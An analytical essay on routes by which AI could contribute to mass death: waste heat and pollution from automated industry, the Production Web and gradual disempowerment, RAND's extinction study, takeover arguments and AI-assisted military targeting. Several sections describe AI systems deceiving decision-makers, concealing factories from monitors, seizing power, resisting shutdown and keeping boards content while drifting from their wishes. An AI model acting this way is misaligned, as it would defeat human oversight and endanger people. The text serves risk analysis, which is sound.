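Solar power would instead require large amounts of land. At an average of 40 watts per square metre of panel, supplying a hundred times today's energy would take about 50 million square kilometres, a third of all the land on Earth. The panels would compete with forests and farms for space. An industrial explosion that ran on sunlight might therefore do its worst damage by reducing habitat and food production, long before the heat became dangerous.

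Engineers could move the panels and factories into space, but this would help the Earth only if the energy were used in space, because power beamed down to the ground would add heat like any other outside source.

### Checking the published heat deadlines

Several recent papers give dates by which heat could make the Earth uninhabitable. The dates are based on very different assumptions, and none is a prediction of when AI will cause a catastrophe.

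Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that it would raise economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use would grow 0.9 times as fast, or 31.5% a year. Waste heat would have to reach about 12,200 times today's energy use. The calculation should therefore be:

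ln(12,200) ÷ 0.315 = about 30 years

Naudé gets 26 years by dividing by 0.35 instead, which leaves out his own 0.9. Elsewhere in the paper he gives about 30 years.

The difference of a few years matters less than the assumption that the economy would grow by 35% a year. Naudé does not show that superintelligence would cause such growth, although the rate is close to the two-year doubling that Binder expects from an economy without fossil fuels. Growth would also have to continue while the planet became too hot for people and for most of the machines' surroundings to function normally. At the same growth rate, energy use would reach a hundred times today's level after about 15 years, and serious harm would begin around then, before the oceans boiled.

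Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that boiling point is 67 years away if energy demand grows by 15% a year. They take that rate from data centres but apply it to all the world's energy use, most of which is unrelated to AI. If data centres alone grew that fast, they would take more than a century to produce the same heat. Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that collecting solar power in space is the obvious next step. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from it.

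The shortest deadline comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, who warn of ecological collapse in less than 6.5 years. They start from the claim that the world is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming, which they treat as a critical threshold. Heating the planet by another 0.3°C would take about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is now gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, because it absorbs more energy from the Sun than it sends back into space:

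1.42 × 10²³ ÷ 2.19 × 10²² = about 6.5 years

The 6.5-year countdown to 1.5°C reflects greenhouse warming, with almost no contribution from machine heat. The 93 terawatt-hours of electricity that AI used in 2025 would account for about one part in 65,000 of the yearly heat gain. Zhu and Zhu call AI's waste heat "currently a minor factor" and describe the 6.5 years as the path without AI's involvement. Passing 1.5°C would make severe damage more likely, but there is no good reason to expect the world's ecosystems to collapse on that date.

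Zhu and Zhu add that heat from uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For a five-year countdown, AI would have to release an average of ten times as much heat from now on as the world's current energy use does. Even Binder's model, which begins with full automation, takes more than two years to double energy output once.

### The Production Web

The owners of automated industry might try to limit side effects such as heat and carbon dioxide. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how they might lose the ability to limit anything. The scenario, called the Production Web, has no villain, and no single AI system takes over.

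1. Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make faster and better decisions, so their competitors have to use it too.
2. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities begin trading mainly with one another. They work too fast for human-run banks and suppliers to keep up.
3. Robots and software replace almost all the workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that courts and regulators find it hard to prove that anyone has suffered harm.
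4. Even the firms' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only keep them content.
5. People realise that the firms are damaging their long-term interests. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the factories are too widespread and well defended to shut down.
6. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines can do without.

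Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the booming firms, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces fastest, and if one company were stopped, another would take its place.

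The last step is more believable for land and water than for oxygen. The atmosphere holds about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen. Naudé notes that burning all the remaining fossil fuels, which would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, would use up only 1–2% of it. People would face famine or poisoned water long before they had trouble breathing. The figures for solar panels suggest how soon farmland could disappear, and a factory can contaminate a town's water within hours.

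### Would firms that obeyed their owners do this?

Some AI safety researchers reply that the Production Web could happen only if the AI systems were already misaligned. A company's shareholders need to eat, drink and breathe. If its automated chief executive served them, it would warn them that the land and water were running out, and it would work as hard to secure food as it did to build factories. They add that keeping people alive would take only a small share of a rich machine economy's output. Governments would also have honest AI advisers, and a few powerful states could force a slowdown if the alternative was their own destruction.

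Critch answers that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can weaken it. An automated chief executive might begin by meeting its board every week. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act alone more often. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to go first. Critch therefore thinks researchers should work on ways for companies and countries to reach agreements, as well as on making each system obedient.

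Critics of Critch accept that competition is a danger, but they say a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a clear case of misalignment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as misalignment. The two sides also disagree about a factual question, namely how much of an advantage a firm gains by ignoring human needs. Critch agrees that looking after people would take few resources in the long run, but he thinks ruthless firms could pull ahead early on, when small differences in speed compound.

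The critics' argument is strongest when everyone depends on the same resource, and weaker for local damage. Some mines already serve their shareholders well while poisoning rivers in countries where none of those shareholders live. Making AI obey its owners would not protect the people downstream, who would still need laws and a government willing to enforce them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment might make that government less willing to act. It is a slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state, in which no AI system seizes power and each step looks reasonable at the time. The Production Web is one version of it.

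Binder describes how it could happen inside a country. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over their rulers. If automated factories supplied the revenue and robots did the fighting, rulers would need the public much less. Binder compares the result to states that live on oil money, whose rulers can ignore their people and often do. He also gives the example of horses, which ploughed fields and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary.

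This matters for the environment because many of the people who suffer from pollution already have little money or political power. Workers can threaten to strike over poisoned water, and voters can remove a minister who allows it. A government that earned nothing from those workers and did not fear the voters could leave a polluting factory running. The pollution could cause a humanitarian disaster even in a very rich country if the people who needed clean water could not make anyone supply it.

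The comparison with oil states also suggests a reason for hope. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. Governments respond to elections, courts and public opinion as well as to their need for taxes. Binder says the outcome is not inevitable. The argument shows that people would lose one important source of influence, which is a reason to secure the others before full automation.

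### Is a growing economy itself misaligned?

O'Neill and colleagues argue that aligning AI with human values first requires an economy aligned with those values. They think today's economy isn't, because it pursues growth even where more growth harms people or nature. Humanity has already crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", limits that Earth scientists have proposed for safe human development. O'Neill and colleagues warn that an AI system developed in such an economy would learn to pursue endless growth, which could destroy humanity.

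The claim about what AI would learn is the weakest part of the argument. A company that wants to grow can still train its models to answer questions accurately or follow a customer's instructions, so its goal does not automatically become the model's goal. But obedient AI could cause the same damage if everyone who gave it instructions wanted to expand. A mining company, for example, could dig up a forest using a capable AI system that does not seek power.

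O'Neill and colleagues also doubt that technology can separate economic growth from environmental damage. They expect the scale of explosive growth to outweigh gains in efficiency, partly because of the rebound effect. Whether they are right depends on which kind of output grows. National income can rise because people spend more on music lessons and medical advice, which use few materials. Binder's calculation concerns physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, so a shift towards services would not make that growth cleaner.

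One proposed alternative is post-growth economics, which aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits instead of increasing national income in rich countries. AI systems would aim for a good enough result rather than the largest possible one, and governments would cap resource use. But billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. Growth could help them, and a cap imposed too early or on the wrong countries would also cause humanitarian harm.

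### Could regulation, cleaner technology or human workers prevent it?

Governments could regulate the machines long before they filled the landscape. Binder expects rules to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that they would stop it. If one American state banned the robots, their owners could build in a neighbouring one. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Binder, also lists competition as a reason a country's restraint might not last.

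But a government can protect a river without banning robots. It can require every factory to clean its waste water and refuse permission to build on farmland. Binder's figures suggest that such rules might be affordable. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would hardly slow growth. Local rules would work less well against carbon dioxide and waste heat, because each country would get all the benefit of its extra production and only part of the warming. Limiting carbon dioxide and waste heat would need an agreement between states.

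Cleaner technology could make each unit of production less harmful, and AI might speed up its development. But if production kept doubling, growth would soon offset a single improvement. If engineers cut the pollution from every factory by 90%, total pollution would return to its old level after 3.3 doublings, or just under three years at Binder's fastest rate. Technology would have to keep improving as quickly as production grew to prevent pollution from rising. Waste heat is even harder to control because filters cannot remove it.

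The strongest reason for doubt is that full automation may not happen, or may take much longer than the calculations assume. One objection, from a forum post sharing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast robots could build more robots, but not when robots will be able to do work such as repairing a blast furnace.

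Forecasts of economic growth differ mainly for this reason. A Nobel prize-winning economist estimated that AI will add about 1% to US output over ten years. Binder criticises this well-known estimate for assuming that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2023, an assumption that is already out of date. Still, writing in August 2026, Binder did not think AI systems were close to AGI, and he said nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050.

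Even a few jobs that only humans could do would make a large difference to how far industry could grow. Binder plays this down because, if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, as everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. He expects AI to master those jobs by then. If it did not, growth would slow sharply after fewer than four and a half doublings. At twenty times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet by only about a quarter of a degree, but twenty times as many mines and coal-fired factories could still ruin the climate and much of the land. The people who held those last jobs would therefore have to use their influence well before production reached that limit.

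## Nuclear war, disease and extreme warming as routes to mass death

Weapons and epidemics can kill far more quickly than pollution from automated industry, which would build up over years. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, examines whether an AI system could use nuclear war, disease or extreme warming to kill everyone.

Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They considered whether an AI system could succeed, but not whether it would try.

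One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but finding none among these three threats would not prove that none exists elsewhere. The conclusions below draw on Vermeer's article and on passages from the full study that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Threat | What RAND considered | Main obstacle to extinction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
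| Nuclear war | Launching all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads | People are too numerous and scattered | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Disease | Engineered diseases that kill nearly everyone they infect | Isolated communities | Possible, but RAND could not tell whether it was likely |
| Extreme warming | A few hundred million tonnes of very potent greenhouse gases | Making that much without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

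### Why today's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. RAND's assumption that an AI system could launch every warhead in existence was therefore generous to the attacker.

Even then, Vermeer's team thought the war would "most likely" fall short of human extinction. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation. Even if an AI system aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The meteor comparison is the weakest of these arguments, because less ash might still be enough to wipe out humans.

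This conclusion also depends on the size of today's arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, says in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* that extinction would take more and bigger bombs, but that a country could apparently build such an arsenal. Factories that doubled their output every year would make building one much easier.

RAND considered three ways in which AI could lead to a nuclear launch. A government might deliberately give AI a part in the decision. An AI system might deceive the decision-makers with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data, such as a fake warning of incoming missiles. Or it might break into the control systems. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", but that this could change if governments built AI into the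 decision or a system gained unauthorised access. Militaries are using AI more, which makes those safeguards especially important and could also help a crisis escalate.

### How a nuclear war could cause famine elsewhere

Most people live far from any likely nuclear target, and for them the greatest danger might be hunger. The theory of nuclear winter describes how a nuclear war could cause it.

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
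2. The fires send soot high into the atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks.
3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.
4. The land cools and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the whole planet. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that they disagree about how much would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, even with arsenals much smaller than those of the 1980s. Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons think severe cooling is unlikely. Ross suspects that institutional interests influence the dispute, since the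 weapons laboratories could lose support if a nuclear attack turned out to endanger the attacker too. But he accepts that the uncertainties are real.

Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Even the largest uses only about a sixth of the world's warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the death toll in each scenario. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. For example, if five estimates are multiplied together and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be 32 times too high or too low.

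The review could not settle RAND's question because it left out radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel is studying the effects of nuclear war, including radiation, and will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

The dispute over soot matters more for famine than for extinction. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, recent research suggests that nuclear winter could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Even if billions died, many people could survive, but it would be by far the worst humanitarian disaster in history.

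### Why disease might not reach everyone

RAND took disease more seriously as a route to extinction. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. His team thinks engineered diseases could probably be deadlier still, and that an AI system could help spread them quickly around the world. The hardest part would be reaching communities that isolated themselves after hearing of the outbreak.

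A simple formula shows why isolation matters so much:

survivors = population × [1 − (share infected × share of infected who die)]

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 survivors. A disease that killed everyone it infected, but infected only 99% of people, would leave 82 million, a hundred times as many. Making a disease deadlier therefore doesn't make extinction much more likely unless the disease also infects almost everyone.

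An AI system trying to kill everyone would have to find the remaining communities and kill them by other means. But the people who ran its power stations and data centres would be among the dead. The study concludes that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. To act in the physical world, the system would need human helpers or robots that could do many kinds of work.

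People misusing AI are the more immediate concern. ABC News notes that in RAND's disease scenario, people still oversaw and carried out the attack. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more dangerous but might also have led to better vaccines. Researchers are separately trying to test how much AI would help an attacker.

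### Why very potent greenhouse gases worried RAND most

RAND argues that speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans.

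The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

Secrecy would be the greatest difficulty. To release 300 million tonnes of gas over ten years, an AI system would have to make about 82,000 tonnes a day and hide the factories, their purpose and the effects of the gas from international monitors. If a government noticed after one year, the system would have made only about 10% of the gas.

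The plan would be easier to carry out if automated firms already ran most mines and chemical plants, because fewer people would be able to notice it. The warming would also be hard to undo, because these gases would keep heating the planet for centuries after the factories closed.

### The four things an AI system would need

From the three scenarios, RAND drew up a list of four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction.

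1. It would need an aim to cause extinction.
2. It would need control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep working without people, because some would survive the first attack.

Vermeer writes that an AI system would fail without all four. But his team thinks somebody could plausibly create a system that had them all, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already building more independent systems and have seen some of them scheme and deceive.

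The list is useful because each requirement gives people a chance to prevent extinction. A government could keep AI away from missile launchers, for example, even if nobody knew the system's aims. But meeting one requirement can make others easier to meet. A persuasive system could talk people into giving it control of a chemical plant, and a large supply of robots would help with both control and survival. In a separate paper, RAND researchers warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. They add that properly applying existing good practice for securing robots could reduce the danger.

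The fourth requirement, being able to survive without people, also matters less for warming than for disease, because long-lived gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI system that released them had stopped. The study does not list this requirement among the minimum requirements for the warming scenario, which include manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI could not yet make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A system would first have to become much better at things such as long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The report's conclusion could soon be outdated, because AI is improving quickly. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

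### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, disagrees with RAND's starting assumption. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless.

The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That was about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the same proportion of the world's population today would be roughly a million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI system had that kind of control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. It might not even need much violence, because it could manipulate people's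 beliefs or steal money to hire them.

This is a good objection to RAND's framing. RAND imagined an AI system attacking a world that was still free to defend itself. After a takeover, monitors might no longer be able to report a suspicious factory, and isolated communities might be unable to stay isolated. The system could also make human workers build the robots that would eventually replace them, so that it could survive without people.

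But the example makes a takeover look easier than it would be. The bombing came during an invasion by a large army, which had already killed other people and could occupy the country afterwards. An AI system would need an equally convincing threat, and nearly 200 governments might not all give in at once. It would still have to control physical systems, persuade people and hide its preparations. The Observatory has therefore shown that an AI system could cause extinction without first killing billions of people, but it has not shown that the system could take over.

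The Observatory also objects that a superintelligent system would have no reason to limit itself to three methods, and that RAND was trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than its researchers. One reader replied that any AI system would have a limited set of tools and that the critics should name a method RAND had missed. RAND cannot rule out methods that nobody has thought of, but nobody can test them either, and they do not become likely just because nobody can disprove them. The Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

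RAND also considered combinations of its three threats. An attacker who used several would not need any one of them to kill everyone. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one. For instance, a small remaining population with a 1% chance of dying out each century would have an almost 10% chance of dying out within 1,000 years. The study expresses more concern than the subheading of Vermeer's article, "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy", suggests. The Observatory makes the same point and praises RAND for concentrating on what AI could do.

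### Would people die after a takeover?

Losing control to an AI system would not necessarily lead to extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an AI safety research group, considers what would happen if misaligned systems seized effectively all power. It estimates a 25% chance that everyone would die as a result within 300 years. If humanity survived, about 35% of people would still die on average, so the expected share of people killed is:

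25% + (75% × 35%) = about 51%

These numbers are guesses from self-described low-effort notes, but the reasons behind them are more useful. The systems might kill people to win or keep power, or because they actively wanted people dead. The largest part of the estimated extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, comes from industrial growth. Machines could boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials, killing people as a side effect.

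That possibility challenges the first item on RAND's list. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is believable for a secret programme to release hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas. But this doesn't show that every route to extinction requires somebody who wants it. A system whose only goal was to build more factories could destroy the conditions people need to live, much as a construction company can destroy an ants' nest without any ill will towards ants.

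Machines that took over might spare humanity if they cared even slightly about people. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. It gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least some reason to do so. One reader put the chance that they would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely. Nobody has observed a takeover, so there is no evidence to settle the disagreement. Even if the machines cared slightly, competition could override that concern, as it does in the Production Web scenario.

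### Five answers to the question of who wants it

People who hear warnings about extinction often ask how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to describe such scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

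| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over most jobs and then politics. Solar panels and other infrastructure replace farmland, and people starve. |
| States | Governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically. A border incident sets off one counterattack after another until the whole world is at war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a disease, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, and the bargaining fails. |
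| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity to end rehearses its attack in realistic computer simulations. |
| AI | An AI system that runs social media gains broader abilities and seizes power. It keeps the survivors content until robots can replace them, then uses them as raw material. |

Every possible omnicide fits at least one row, because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. A case that fits several rows goes in the first that applies. The intention doesn't have to be to kill everyone. If a government meant to destroy only an enemy's army but the war killed almost all of humanity, the case would still belong under "states".

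Only one of the five rows requires the AI system to have the goal of killing people. In three others, people supply the intention, so a perfectly obedient system could do the killing. RAND allows for this because the "actor" it describes as seeking extinction could be human. But the rows for nobody, states and institutions include disasters in which no one wants humanity to end. Preventing AI from developing the goal of killing people would leave those routes open.

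The stories are much less reliable than the classification. They give a possible example for each category but don't show that any of them is likely, and several omit the step that RAND found hardest. In the simulation story, for example, the attackers solve every problem in rehearsal, but there is no explanation of how they would reach people on remote islands. The disease story ends with "most humans" dead, which RAND would not count as extinction. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out falling birth rates, which could end humanity without anyone being killed.

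Some experts think such stories do more harm than good. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. His criticism is a reason to be suspicious when an AI company tells such a story, but it does not show which step in the story would fail. Human extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out", according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarly literature.

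### How much easier mass death would be

Most of the obstacles to human extinction would not prevent a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people. Two of RAND's four requirements for extinction would largely not apply. Nobody would have to intend extinction, because a government might only want to win a war. The AI system would not have to survive without people, since the attack could do its damage in the first few months. The attack would still require control of some dangerous system, or help from people who had it, but it would not have to reach every isolated village.

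A disease could cause mass death without bringing humanity close to extinction. If it infected half the world and killed 1% of those infected, about 41 million people would die, nearly as many as the lower estimate for the 1918 influenza. If it killed 20% of them, 820 million would die, or a tenth of humanity. In both cases billions of people would survive, thousands of times as many as with the disease that leaves 820,000 survivors, but many families would still lose someone and hospitals would run out of beds.

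Even a nuclear war that didn't involve the largest arsenals could reduce food supplies in other countries. Ross describes research suggesting that a war between India and Pakistan could reduce China's rice harvest for a decade. Countries that import much of their food would suffer if exporters stopped selling grain abroad, and the poorest households would run out of money first. According to the National Academies, soot and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer, letting in more ultraviolet light, which harms living things.

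A programme to cause extreme warming could create a humanitarian disaster even if somebody stopped it partway. If monitors found the factories halfway through, humanity would probably survive, but half the gas would already be in the air. The extra heat would last for centuries, and people in the hottest countries would have to move or adapt.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". He would rather reduce the dangers directly, for instance with fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for epidemics. The Observatory calls a wait-and-see approach irresponsible. A decision about AI should also take into account catastrophes that humanity would survive. If AI made a nuclear war or a severe epidemic even slightly more likely, the expected number of deaths could be very large. An extra 0.1%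 chance of an event that killed a billion people adds a million expected deaths.

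## War and the loss of power, water and health care

Armies already use AI to help choose what to attack. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They had struck 13,000 by the end of the first month.

Three military uses of AI matter most for civilians: weapons that select and attack targets on their own, software that recommends targets to people, and systems that inform decisions about nuclear weapons. Civilians can also die far from any battlefield when an attack or a fault cuts off their electricity, water or medical care.

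### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law sets three main rules for attacks. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a military target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

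*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains how UN investigators applied the laws of war to two American strikes on the first day of the Iran war. They concluded that a missile strike on a primary school in Minab was indiscriminate because US forces had recklessly failed to verify the target. They found a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd disproportionate because the weapon scattered fragments over a wide area. Rona thinks the investigators could have argued their case more convincingly.

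These rules bind people, so a commander cannot hand responsibility to a computer. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, has also urged governments to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These would ban weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The rules would limit other autonomous weapons to certain targets, places and periods, and require that a person be able to step in and switch them off. The ICRC also says that software which recommends targets should support human judgement rather than replace it.

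### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out that dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with autonomous guns that shoot down incoming missiles. But a missile over the open sea is much easier to recognise than a soldier in a town.

Imagine that an army sends 200 armed drones to destroy military lorries on a road.

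1. A commander gives the drones a description of the target, an area and a time limit. If the description is too broad, it also fits farm lorries.
2. The drones take an hour to arrive. By then the soldiers have left and families are fleeing along the same road.
3. A drone finds a vehicle that matches and attacks it. Nobody looks at the picture first, so nobody notices the children in the back.
4. The other drones run the same software and make the same mistake within minutes, before headquarters has heard about the first one.

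Soldiers make terrible mistakes too, but 200 soldiers would not all make the same one, and some might refuse to fire.

Supporters of these weapons reply that a drone doesn't take revenge and, with no life to protect, can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. In Ukraine, pilots often choose the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so that it can still hit the target if the enemy jams the radio. This could well spare some bystanders, but there is little public data on how many. Evidence of harm is also limited. UN experts reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had been active in Libya, but did not establish that the drones had killed anyone.

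Large swarms of drones could in principle kill on a much greater scale. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They concluded that swarms were unlikely to reach it soon, because drones cost too much and factories made too few of them to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. That argument has since weakened. Ukraine said it built more than two million drones in 2024, and automated factories could build far more. An attacker would still have to transport the drones and get them past jamming and other defences.

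### Software that recommends targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it worked. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted messages and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to do it, including which weapons to use, but people still made the decision. Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that calls for a compulsory pause and an independent audit after serious civilian harm.

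Speed is the main attraction. New military technology lets armed forces attack more targets than in earlier wars, and much faster, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The effect on civilians depends on two numbers:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a day and kills ten civilians a day, one for every ten strikes. New software halves the number of civilians killed per strike but allows 500 strikes a day. The army now kills 25 civilians a day, even though its officers can truthfully say their targeting is more precise.

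The Iran war so far does not support the argument, which officers might make, that a faster campaign ends a war sooner and saves lives overall. Almost nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Speed also leaves less time to check targets. If an analyst needs two hours to check one target, 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 250 analysts. Armies avoid some of this rush by preparing target lists before a war, but a target checked years ago may have changed use since then.

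### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside an Iranian naval base, and US records still listed the building as part of the base. The strike on the school killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a UN count reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The strike's planners never saw the analyst's note because it was in a system not connected to theirs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An internet search could also have revealed the school.

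How much AI was to blame is still disputed. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. Semafor's sources also blamed people, and it reported that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the school was a fixed site on an old list. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

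Both accounts could be true. People may have entered the wrong information, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer may have trusted that recommendation without checking it. In that case, AI made a human error easier to act on.

The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed faulty maps. Staff cuts may also have contributed to the mistake in Minab. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had drastically reduced it the year before, according to Michigan Public (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The laws of war require those precautions whether or not the attacker uses AI.

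### Has AI made targeting safer?

In Minab, AI software could have compared the old record with recent satellite images, found the analyst's note, searched public listings and warned that the building was a school. Checking every target this way before every strike could save many lives, which is the military case for AI. But the results of military AI so far have been much less encouraging.

In 2019, during the American raid on the leader of the Islamic State group in Barisha, Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine whether the people inside were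 fighters.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose and no evidence that AI had reduced it. It is unclear whether AI caused the increase, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

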